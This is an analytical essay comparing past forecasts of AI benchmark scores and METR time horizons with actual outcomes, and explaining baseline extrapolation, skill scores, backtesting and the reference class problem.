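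Participants in the XPT were still updating their forecasts in October 2022, four months after the jump on MATH, so they could have learned from how badly earlier forecasters had underestimated progress. The superforecasters still gave the June 2025 result on MATH only a 9.3% chance. This suggests that they adjusted too little after the first jump, which is harder to excuse than failing to foresee it.

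Forecasters did not consistently underestimate progress across AI as a whole. Levermore found that AI had progressed faster than forecast in 2016 at writing text and computer code, but more slowly at games and robotics. Forecasts in Open Philanthropy's Metaculus tournament likewise showed no overall bias, although those for benchmarks were too low.

Judging by the multi-year record, superforecasters probably underestimated progress on language and mathematics benchmarks between 2022 and 2025. Experts may have done so too, but their four results are weak evidence. But moving every AI forecast earlier to correct for this would have made the 2016 forecasts about robots and games worse.

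## Results of forecasts made about a year ahead

The results of one-year forecasts have varied widely between groups and years. These forecasts should be easier than three-year forecasts, because forecasters already know most of the methods that will set the next records.

### Steinhardt's contest

In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt commissioned a Hypermind contest that asked participants for probability distributions over the best score on each of four benchmarks, including MATH and MMLU, as of June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025.

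For June 2022, the forecasters expected a score of 12.7% on MATH. The actual score was 50.3%, set by Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on mathematical text. On both MATH and MMLU, the outcomes fell in the far upper tail of the forecast distributions, so the probability integral transform (PIT) values were close to 1. The forecasters were also too certain, since a much wider distribution could have allowed for the 38-point error on MATH.

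Steinhardt had the impression from informal conversations that experts, himself included, had expected even less progress. He published his own distributions for the second round on July 17, 2022. In June 2023 the best score on MATH was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the best score on MMLU was at his 66th percentile. The Metaculus community's forecasts from the same day were similar but slightly higher. Steinhardt's forecast was too high on MATH and too low, by a larger margin, on MMLU, so he judged that Metaculus had done slightly better.

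Hypermind's second round closed four weeks later, which gave its participants time to read Steinhardt's forecasts. On MATH they did better than he did, with a narrower distribution that still contained the outcome. On MMLU the outcome was again far above their range. At one point their median was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had calculated that combining the methods of two existing models would give 74.2%. One participant recalled that an earlier version of the platform had limited how wide a distribution participants could draw, which may partly explain the problem.

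Steinhardt also wanted to include the experts and superforecasters from the XPT, but by his account the tournament had asked about 2024 and 2030, not June 2023, so he couldn't score them on the same outcomes. Instead, he looked up the probability that the Metaculus forecast for 2024, as it stood in August 2023, gave to scores above each group's 95th percentile. A calibrated group should see outcomes that high about 5% of the time. The Metaculus forecast implied about 25% on MATH and 50% on MMLU for the superforecasters, and 15% and 30% for the experts.

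Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and himself roughly tied for first, followed by the XPT experts, the XPT superforecasters and Hypermind. The ranking of the two XPT groups is weaker evidence than the rest because it compares forecasts with each other rather than with outcomes. The comparison between Metaculus, Steinhardt and Hypermind uses real outcomes, but only two.

Steinhardt's written reasoning helps show how much of his success was luck. He had listed several possible sources of improvement on MATH and expected only some of them to contribute, but most did. He also made two mistakes that partly cancelled out. He forgot that larger models are usually trained on more data, which made his forecast too low, and that the next record might come from a model with less mathematical training than Minerva, which made it too high. The outcome also depended on the contest's rules. The record-setting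 paper described a better way of choosing among a model's answers, which added about 10 points, but Steinhardt disqualified that result because its training had used data that the rules didn't allow.

### AI Digest's survey for 2025

AI Digest recruited its 421 respondents mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. They were a fairly junior group. Epoch AI reports that 73% claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, and that 80% of those had five years or less. They also had unusually high expectations of AI, with half expecting that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

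Survey respondents gave a median for each benchmark rather than a full distribution, and fewer than two in five added the optional 80% interval. The group forecast is the median of the respondents' medians.

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Outcome | Outcome minus median | 80% intervals containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.03 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 points | 87.0% |
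| Cybench | 62% | 82% | +20 points | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 points | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 points | 76.5% |

The average error on the four benchmarks scored in percentages was about 10 points, much smaller than the 38-point error on MATH in 2022. The errors went in both directions, though four of the five outcomes were above the median.

Respondents also gave 684 intervals for the five benchmarks, and 557 of these (81%) contained the outcome, almost exactly the share that good calibration requires. But there were only five outcomes to compare the intervals with. If the Cybench score had been high enough that only 30% of that benchmark's intervals contained it, the overall share would have been 74%. The OSWorld figure may also be based on the original outcome of 66.3%, which Epoch AI's appendix still gives, but this matters little because the share is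 80% without OSWorld.

The close match on FrontierMath is partly a coincidence. The median forecast was about 30 points below the outcome among people who answered before OpenAI announced its o3 model, and about 10 points above it among those who answered afterwards. (Epoch AI writes "30%" and "10%", but presumably means percentage points, since o3's reported 24% had already passed the earlier group's median.) The combined median of 40% fell between the two. If the survey had closed before the announcement, its error on FrontierMath would have been nearly as large as Hypermind's on MATH.

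The rankings also suggest that later respondents had an advantage. The AI Futures Project reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of its staff, came 41st out of 413 overall and 8th among the 138 people who answered before o3 was announced. So only 8 of the top 41 had answered before the announcement, whereas about 14 would be expected from their share of respondents. Ajeya Cotra still came third with forecasts she registered on December 13, 2024, about a week before the announcement. In her Planned Obsolescence review, she found that she had overestimated progress on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath.

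Respondents' explanations suggest some reasons for the other errors. Some who forecast low scores on Cybench thought that AI companies would avoid publishing high scores on a cybersecurity test because these might attract scrutiny. Others expected the tasks to be hard but didn't extend the existing trend. On SWE-bench Verified, people who forecast high scores argued that companies were training their models specifically for it and that scores usually rise quickly once they start to climb. Epoch AI considers these arguments broadly right and was puzzled that the final score was not closer to 90%. Between them, the models it had tested could solve 87% of the problems, but no single model had solved that many.

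The same people did less well on questions other than benchmarks. Their median probabilities that OpenAI's risk ratings would rise were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and 65% for model autonomy. All three ratings rose, so the average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time. Respondents also underestimated the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which was $30.4 billion against a median forecast of $16 billion. They overestimated how many Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, expecting 2% when the result was about 0.6%. Accurate benchmark forecasts therefore don't guarantee that the same group can forecast the effects of AI.

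### The expert panel's first outcomes

LEAP is a different test because its organisers chose the experts for their professional standing. Actual results passed, or nearly passed, two of its benchmark forecasts for 2026 soon after the panelists made them.

The first forecast concerned LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, panelists answered between November 20 and December 20, 2025. The median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 33%, matching the median forecast for 2030.

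This was a clear miss, but it is weaker evidence about AI's abilities than the percentages suggest. A reader commented on the institute's post that the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five of them, while each of the four leading models at the time of the question had solved one. Together, those four had solved three different problems, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the number AI systems had already solved. If the 15 problems were a random sample of similar ones, the 95% interval for GPT-5.2's true success rate would run from about 15% to 58%. Forecasters should have allowed for such jumps, since each additional problem solved raised the score by nearly 7 percentage points.

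The second forecast was for the longest 80% time horizon that any system would reach by the end of 2026. When the survey opened on April 20, the record was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which already exceeded the public's median. The experts' median would be exactly right only if the record rose by another 10% in the remaining eight months of the year.

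It has probably risen further. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from METR's November update, describes fast progress that is becoming harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports from the same update that the best models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

METR's headline figures normally refer to 50% success, so the working week can't be compared directly with the panel's forecast for 80% success. In April the 80% record was 1.5 hours, about an eighth of METR's estimate of about 12 hours at 50% success for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. If the same ratio applied to a 40-hour week, the 80% horizon would now be about five hours, well above the experts' median. This is a rough estimate, partly because METR has added longer tasks to its test.

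The measurements are also uncertain. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. This uncertainty tends to push records upwards, since the highest of several uncertain estimates is more likely to be an overestimate. A panelist could therefore judge the abilities of future models correctly and still forecast too low a record.

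Cotra had a similar experience with the 50% horizon. Early in 2026, when the record was 4 hours and 49 minutes, her median for the end of the year was 24 hours and her 80th percentile was about 40 hours. She started from the long-run trend, which pointed to slightly under 20 hours, and raised her estimate in case progress had sped up. Weeks later, she concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that she had still been too cautious. If Faisal's working week refers to 50% success, the outcome so far is around her 80th percentile. That is fairly ordinary for one forecast and doesn't by itself suggest that her range was too narrow.

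Superforecasters now seem to expect at least as much progress as experts on some benchmarks. In the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters gave lower probabilities than experts to the actual results on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY. On LEAP's time horizon questions, however, they expected slightly more progress than experts. Their median forecast for when the 80% time horizon would reach eight hours was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

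The institute does not appear to have published accuracy scores for the panel yet. It could already score at least the forecasts for FrontierMath on January 1, 2026. Panelists gave quartiles for that question, so the scores would reflect their uncertainty as well as their medians.

### The Riemann hypothesis

LEAP also asked about a milestone in mathematics that is not measured by a score. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 277 experts gave median probabilities of 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040 that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the six problems then unsolved, appeared in November 2026, about fourteen months after the survey closed.

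The experts were not necessarily far too cautious about 2027, because a solution must meet two conditions to count. Murphy and colleagues require credible reports from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, that AI, or people with substantial help from AI, have solved a problem. A majority of five specialists must also agree that the AI-assisted part was original, important and unlikely to have been possible without AI.

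In an interview with the Forecasting Research Institute, the superforecaster Dan Mayland explained that this wording mattered so much because the Clay Institute recognises a solution only after it has been published in a suitable outlet, at least two years have passed, and mathematicians generally accept it. He therefore gave only a 2% probability for 2027, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. On his reading, a proof from November 2026 can't count before November 2028, so the 2027 question would resolve as "no" and the panel's 10% forecast would get an excellent Brier score of 0.01. If the organisers instead accepted an earlier statement from the Clay Institute, the same forecast would score 0.81.

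The 2030 question is uncertain for the same reason. For the only previous solution, to the Poincaré conjecture, the award came more than seven years after publication. A similar delay would push recognition of the Riemann proof past 2030.

Many panelists with low forecasts mentioned the two-year rule, so their probabilities reflected their beliefs about both AI and the Clay Institute's procedures. The published medians are not enough to separate the two. The 2040 forecasts are easier to judge because a delay of a few years hardly affects them. A quarter of the experts gave 30% or less, which now looks much too pessimistic.

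This is still a single event, and some of the forecasters who expected it may have been right for the wrong reason. Those who gave high probabilities often cited a January 2025 statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company was close to solving one of the problems. Press reports later identified that problem as Navier–Stokes, not the Riemann hypothesis. Others cited AI's progress on FrontierMath and its Olympiad gold medals. The proof supports their view that such results were relevant to research mathematics, which was disputed by panelists who saw them as a different kind of challenge.

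### The AI 2027 scenario

The AI Futures Project's scenario AI 2027, published in April 2025, described much faster AI progress than the LEAP experts expected. In the scenario, AI systems take over AI research in 2027. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened. It gave each quantitative prediction a pace multiplier, where 1 means that progress matched the scenario and 0.5 means that it was half as fast.

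Their overall estimate was about 0.65. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which mostly grew as predicted, so they averaged within each category first. A simple average of the 15 predictions gives 0.75, and the median is 0.84.

One of the scenario's largest errors was on SWE-bench Verified. It predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was 74.5%, a gain less than a fifth as large as predicted. Its revenue forecast for the leading company, however, was slightly too low, at $18 billion compared with about $20 billion for OpenAI.

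The result for the 80% time horizon depends on the version of the scenario's forecast. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as a central curve from the scenario's model predicted, but only 0.66 times as fast as the originally published curve, which contained an error. Even the better result only weakly supports the scenario, because a curve that becomes much steeper later can match the first year's data almost as well as one that doesn't. The central curve rises to about 120 hours, or three working weeks, by the end of 2026, while the record in May was 3.1 hours.

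Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of task AI completes at 80% success in OpenAI's own work grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the scenario implied. This is evidence about the scenario's description of AI at work, but it doesn't show that METR's measurements of its own tasks were wrong or that people forecast those measurements badly.

A pace of 0.65 also can't show whether the forecasters were well calibrated, because a scenario describes one path in detail and gives no probability that progress will be slower. If they had thought there was a 40% chance of progress at 0.65 or less, the result would be unremarkable, but if they had put the chance at 2%, it would be a serious error. Their staff did much better in AI Digest's survey than the scenario's multiplier might suggest. Besides Kokotajlo, Jonas Vollmer came 10th and Thomas Larsen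 16th, although all three did worst on benchmarks where they had expected too much progress.

### Why the 2025 medians were closer

The AI Digest respondents may have been more accurate than earlier forecasters simply because they expected faster progress. The contrast with LEAP supports this. Half of AI Digest's respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, while LEAP's median expert in 2026 expected a somewhat similar milestone in 2050, assuming it happens this century. LEAP's experts then set their benchmark forecasts too low.

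But the survey's own results count against this explanation. Respondents who expected such machines by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the others, yet their average score was slightly worse (−0.014 compared with +0.059). The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). This comparison is limited because 90% of respondents expected such machines by 2040, so even the more cautious half had high expectations. The two surveys also asked about different benchmarks, except for FrontierMath at the end of 2025. LEAP's results on that question would allow a more direct comparison, although its panelists answered months later.

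Better information about current scores is a more convincing explanation. On FrontierMath, the news about o3 reduced the error from about 30 points to 10. The survey's starting figure for revenue relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and Epoch AI thinks a newer figure would have reduced the error, but that the forecasts would still have been too low. But current data can't be the whole explanation, because LEAP's experts also saw recent scores and still expected too little progress.

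Some forecasters may also have learned from earlier mistakes, though not every group did. By late 2024 they had seen MATH scores rise far faster than expected, and the high forecasts for SWE-bench Verified suggest that some no longer assumed slow progress. But Hypermind's participants missed on MMLU in 2022 and again in 2023, and LEAP's experts were too low in late 2025, when the earlier errors were well known.

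Luck must account for some of the improvement. Two of the five medians were almost exactly right, but one of those fell between two groups of inaccurate forecasts, and the other, on RE-Bench, matched a final score that left out two of the seven tasks. The survey also happened to be open when the year's biggest surprise in mathematics came, so two-thirds of the respondents could take it into account. Hypermind's participants in 2021 could not do the same with Minerva's results.

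Up-to-date information and good timing probably explain much of the improvement, and the respondents' high expectations may have helped. AI Digest's next survey will be a useful check. It asks about the end of 2026 and closed on January 25 of that year, before METR measured large increases in time horizons.

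## Comparing experts with simple extrapolation

AI Digest's respondents missed the best SWE-bench Verified score of 2025 by 7.1 percentage points. Whether that is a small error depends on how far off someone with no knowledge of AI would have been after copying the current record or extending its trend. Forecasters call such simple rules baseline forecasts. A skill score measures how much of the baseline's error a forecaster removed:

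skill = 1 − (forecaster's average error / baseline's average error)

The error can be any score for which lower is better and zero is perfect, such as absolute error or the CRPS. A perfect forecaster has a skill of 1, one who matches the baseline has a skill of 0, and one who does worse has negative skill.

The result depends heavily on the baseline. A forecast that SWE-bench Verified would stay at 55%, the older starting figure, would have missed by 25.9 points, which gives AI Digest's respondents a skill of 0.73. A forecast of no change from o3's 71.7% would have missed by only 9.2 points, which lowers their skill to 0.23.

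Skill scores also become unstable when the baseline is almost exactly right, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. Averaging the errors over many questions before dividing reduces this problem. A forecaster who expects the organisers to divide question by question can also improve her expected score by moving her forecast towards the baseline, because her errors count most when the baseline does well. Subtracting the baseline's score from hers removes this incentive. Her forecast doesn't affect the baseline's score, so the difference is still a proper score if the original score was proper.

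### Turning simple rules into distributions

Experts state probabilities, so a fair baseline needs a probability distribution too. For the no-change rule, the analyst can build one from the rule's past errors. Suppose the best score on a benchmark is now 60%, and it rose by 0, 2, 5 and 11 points in the last four half-years. The forecast for the next half-year is then 60%, 62%, 65% or 71%, with equal probability. Because a record can't fall, the rule's errors are always forecasts that were too low. The distribution's median is therefore above the current score unless the record did not change in at least half of the past periods.

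A linear trend assumes that the score rises by the same number of points each month. Suppose the best score on an invented benchmark was 20%, 27%, 31%, 38% and 44% at three-month intervals. A straight line through these scores rises by about 2 points a month and reaches 67% a year after the last one. The standard deviation of the forecast for time t is

s × √(1 + 1/n + (t − t̄)² / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²)

where s is the typical distance of past scores from the line, n is the number of scores, and t̄ is their average date. The 1 allows for the scatter of the new score, 1/n for uncertainty about the line's height, and the last term for uncertainty about its slope, which matters more the further ahead one looks. For the invented benchmark, this gives an 80% range from 64% to 70%.

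A logistic curve flattens as the score approaches 100%, but it is a straight line on the logit scale. The analyst can therefore use the same formula on that scale, then convert the ends of the range back into percentages.

| Time after the last score | No change | Linear | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 44% | 67% | 71% |
| Two years | 44% | 91% | 88% |
| Three years | 44% | 115% | 96% |

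The linear forecast becomes impossible in the third year. Even after one year, the logistic forecast of 71% falls outside the linear trend's 80% range, although both curves pass close to all five scores. The formula for the range assumes that the analyst chose the right curve, so the range is too narrow if that choice is in doubt.

Time horizons have no upper limit, and analysts usually fit an exponential trend to them:

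H(t) = H₀ × 2^((t − t₀)/d)

H₀ is the horizon at the starting date t₀, and d is the doubling time. The horizon follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so the formula for the spread still applies, with errors measured in doublings instead of percentage points. METR found that an exponential fitted the horizons of models released from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic curve. It rejected a logistic curve because growth had not yet slowed, so small differences in the data could produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

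Bootstrapping is another way to get a distribution. The analyst draws random samples from the past results, refits the curve to each sample, and collects the forecasts. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) did this 10,000 times to forecast when AI agents would reach certain scores. Their 95% interval for reaching 90% on SWE-bench Verified ran from October 2025 to September 2027. The interval for matching the human experts on RE-Bench, where they had fewer scores, ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

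### How a backtest works

A backtest shows how well a rule would have done in the past:

1. The analyst picks a past date and removes every result that nobody had by then.
2. She fits the rule to the remaining results.
3. She uses it to forecast a later date that has also already passed.
4. She scores the forecast against what happened.
5. She moves the starting date forward, adds the results that had come out by then, and repeats the process.

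Pimpale and colleagues sorted 38 language models by release date and divided them into four groups of about equal size. They tested each method on every group after the first, fitting it each time to all the older groups. The targets were six benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro and the hardest problems from MATH.

They compared two kinds of method for predicting a benchmark score from a model's release date. One kind predicts the score directly. The other first predicts a general measure of ability from the date, then predicts the score from that measure. The two measures were a model's Elo rating, which comes from users choosing between two models' answers, and PC-1, the single number that best summarises a model's results across many benchmarks.

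For record-setting models, the direct method had a root mean squared error of 12.5 percentage points. Going through Elo reduced it to 9.5 points, and going through PC-1 reduced it to 8.2, a skill of 0.34 relative to the direct method. But when forecasts started from training compute instead of the date, going through Elo increased the error from 11.9 to 19.7 points. Each test had so few record-setting models that some of these differences are probably noise. Some test periods were only two months long, so the backtest is weak evidence about forecasts a year ahead. It also tested only the central forecasts, not the width of the ranges.

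Backtests can make an extrapolation rule look better than it is, partly because organisations revise old scores. METR, for example, revised GPT-5's time horizon from 138 to 214 minutes, a difference equal to 83 days of progress if horizons double every 131 days. An analyst who backtests a forecast from autumn 2025 with the newer figure is using information that no forecaster had at the time.

The choice of benchmarks can also bias the result. People tend to remember benchmarks on which scores rose quickly, and may stop running tests on which AI made no progress. An analyst who backtests a rising trend only on well-known benchmarks may therefore leave out many of the cases in which it would have failed. Pimpale and colleagues chose the three benchmarks they went on to forecast partly for their popularity, because they wanted to compare their results with other people's.

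Analysts may also choose the shape of the curve after seeing which one fits. When someone tries six methods and reports the best, its past error will usually be smaller than its future error, because it did best partly by luck. A fair backtest would choose the method again at every starting date, using only data from before that date.

The exponential trend in time horizons also depends on a choice of scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human working time. He found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. By METR's estimates, GPT-4 was near the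 start of this easier range and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 60 minutes, was past its end. That is a reason to expect horizons to double more slowly afterwards, but they have doubled faster, so progress in AI abilities may have sped up by more than the change in doubling times indicates.

### Two tests on benchmark scores

Individual benchmarks often fill up within months, which leaves little history for a trend. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a common scale. Their method is also the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It models the score of model m on benchmark b as

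score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b determines how quickly scores rise with capability. σ is the logistic function, so a model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 has 2.65. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67.

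Ho and colleagues then fitted a straight line to data up to September 2024 and found that it slightly underestimated the following year's progress. They deliberately chose a difficult date, just before reasoning models arrived, and every model that later set a record on the scale was a reasoning model. The small error is therefore encouraging for the trend rule, but it comes from a single starting date. The test was also easier than a real forecast if the capability estimates used benchmark results from after September 2024.

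The error might have been much larger over a longer period. When Ho and colleagues allowed the trend to bend once, the best fit put the bend in April 2024, when growth rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. A forecaster who kept using the earlier rate would underestimate progress by about a third of a unit after one year and by one unit after three years, which is nearly the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

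Pimpale and colleagues published projections in February 2025 that can be compared directly with people's forecasts. For SWE-bench Verified in January 2026, they projected 54% for agents with simple software around the model and 87% for the best publicly known setups. The gap comes from elicitation, the effort developers put into drawing out a model's performance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems with Pimpale and colleagues' simple software, while the best public system using the same model solved 62.2%. The record of 80.9% should be compared only with the 87% projection, because the 54% projection was not a forecast of the record.

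| Benchmark | Trend projection | AI Digest median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

On the first two benchmarks, the trend was slightly more accurate than the survey. Its average error was about 11 points, compared with about 13.5 for the respondents, so their skill relative to the trend was −0.23. On RE-Bench the respondents did far better than the trend, even allowing for the two tasks missing from the final score. But the trend projection for that benchmark used only METR's scores for eight models, and METR had made little effort to improve those scores. Pimpale and colleagues warned that the projection might be too low and that their method didn't account for models learning to use more computing power while answering. The respondents may have allowed for this, since many of them answered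 after the o3 announcement.

### Extending the time-horizon trend

The choice of past data matters even more for time horizons. METR put the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in late November 2025, at 320 minutes under version 1.1 of its task suite. The same version gives a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. There are 402 days from the model's release to the end of 2026, so the trend since 2023 gives

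320 × 2^(402/131) ≈ 2,685 minutes, or about 45 hours

METR's long-run doubling time is 196 days. That figure relies on version 1.0 estimates for the three oldest models, because METR didn't retest them. The table compares the three trends and shows when each would reach 167 hours, about a month of human work.

| Doubling time | Models used | Horizon at the end of 2026 | Date of a 167-hour horizon |
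|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | Since 2019 | 22 hours | July 2028 |
| 131 days | Since 2023 | 45 hours | September 2027 |
| 89 days | Since 2024 | 122 hours | February 2027 |

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper on the measure, projected that the trend would reach a one-month horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2031. The long-run trend now points to the early end of that range, and both faster trends point to dates well before it.

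Combining METR's intervals for the starting horizon (170 to 729 minutes) and the doubling time (107 to 161 days) turns the 45-hour forecast into a distribution. If the two errors are independent, the 95% range for the end of 2026 is roughly 21 to 116 hours. The long-run trend gives a forecast close to the bottom of this range, and the fastest trend gives one just above the top. The choice of which years to fit can move the forecast about as much as the measured uncertainty in the starting horizon and doubling time combined.

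METR later lowered recent horizons by up to 20%, and the same correction would reduce the 45 hours to as little as 36. The forecast also applies only to tasks like those in METR's suite, which are mostly software tasks. METR (2026) reports that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision.

Checking the forecast is difficult because METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and all three trends pass that level before the end of 2026. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and used estimates for the rest. It added the warning on May 8, 2026, about six weeks before the 131-day trend would have reached 16 hours. Even if a forecast of 45 hours were correct, no one could confirm it with this version of the suite.

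The best available check is the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, which, according to Faisal, put the best models' time horizon at about a working week, or 40 hours. The three trends give 19, 36 and 89 hours for that date. This favours the middle trend, provided that the working week refers to 50% success and that METR's newer, longer tasks haven't changed the scale much.

### What experts can add

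An expert who only extrapolates the trend has no skill relative to simple extrapolation. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, even the median of all forecasts failed to beat simple extrapolation. Experts have the best chance of beating it when the rate of progress is about to change, because they may know about a new training method before it affects published scores.

Ajeya Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026 shows how hard it is to compare experts with simple extrapolation. In January, her median forecast was a time horizon of 24 hours, slightly above the just under 20 hours implied by the long-run trend. In METR's version 1.0 data, horizons had doubled every 109 days since 2024, and extending that faster trend would have given about 62 hours, so she put most of the weight on the older, slower one. If 40 hours is right, the long-run trend was too low by one doubling and Cotra's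 median by about three-quarters of a doubling, which gives her a skill of roughly 0.26 relative to that trend.

In March, she raised her guess to more than 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, if anyone could measure a horizon that long. Compared with 40 hours, this is too high by at least 1.3 doublings, a larger error than the long-run trend's. The tests measure long tasks poorly, so the true horizon could be well above 40 hours. But on the evidence so far, only the smaller of her two adjustments to the trend made her forecast more accurate.

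Simple rules can also respond to a change once it has started. Ho and colleagues simulated benchmark data in which progress suddenly doubled in speed, and their method usually detected the change within two to three months. It also raised false alarms in an average of 38% of simulations with no change. Experts could therefore improve on simple rules by predicting a change before it appears in the data, or by recognising which apparent changes are noise.

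The latest apparent change in the pace of AI progress seems to have surprised several experts. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI's help with research. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

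These expectations look too low, but they are difficult to score. Greenblatt's range has no stated probability, and it may not refer to the same measure. thezvi also notes that the case for sustained acceleration depends on including unreleased models. Looking only at public models, one could argue that the rate didn't change apart from a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusion.

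A better test would be to ask experts every year for the probability that progress will speed up by a stated factor, and to score every answer. Scoring only the years in which progress did speed up would favour people who always predict it. Suppose it happens in two years out of ten. Someone who says 90% every year has a Brier score of 0.01 in those two years, while someone who says 20% every year scores 0.64. Over all ten years, the first person's average is 0.65 and the second's is 0.16. The second person's forecast is the useful baseline, because an expert who can foresee changes in the rate of progress should beat someone who knows only how often they happen.

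## Are there enough comparable precedents?

To estimate how often something happens, a forecaster needs a list of past cases, and there is usually more than one reasonable list. Suppose the best score on a new mathematics benchmark written by specialists is 40%, and an expert gives a 60% chance that it will pass 80% within three years. Suppose also that the best score once stood at 40% on twenty earlier benchmarks, and that it passed 80% within three years on 14 of them. It did so on all six of the twenty that tested mathematics, but on only one of the five that specialists wrote.

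The past frequency is therefore 70%, 100% or 20%, and the expert's 60% looks a little cautious, much too cautious or far too optimistic. This is the reference class problem. Every case belongs to many classes with different frequencies, and the data alone don't show which class to use. Choosing the most similar cases doesn't solve the problem, because there are few of them. In the example, only one earlier benchmark was a mathematics test written by specialists, and one case is almost no evidence.

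Analysts can also look beyond benchmarks for precedents, to earlier AI milestones or the progress of other technologies. These sources differ in how many cases they contain and how closely those cases resemble a benchmark forecast.

### Earlier benchmarks

The obvious reference class for a forecast of a benchmark score is the scores on older benchmarks. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) studied 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing, using results from the public collection Papers With Code. Only 51% had results from three or more dates, so nearly half had almost no history to count.

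They then sorted 1,079 curves of record scores by shape, using only curves with at least five entries over at least a year. Of these, 460 (43%) rose steadily, 378 (35%) rose early and then levelled off, and 241 (22%) stayed nearly flat before jumping.

An analyst can't compare these figures directly with the expert's 60%, because they describe the shapes of curves rather than how often scores passed a threshold in a given time. A curve may level off because systems have reached the ceiling, because methods have stopped improving or because researchers have lost interest. The jumps are more useful, because if a fifth of all curves jumped after a flat period, a forecaster should allow for a jump even on a benchmark where scores have recently been flat.

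Some of those jumps may come from gaps in the data, because missing records make a curve look flatter and then steeper than it was. Ott and colleagues estimated from a sample of 365 papers that Papers With Code contained about a third of all record results. Only 14 of the sampled papers reported a record, so the true share could plausibly be between a fifth and three-fifths.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, provide newer evidence, from 60 text benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably distinguish the leading models, and they measure this with an index:

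saturation index = exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

The index is close to 1 when the gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models is small compared with the noise. It was high, defined as 0.7 or more, for 29 of the 60 benchmarks. The share with a high index was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old.

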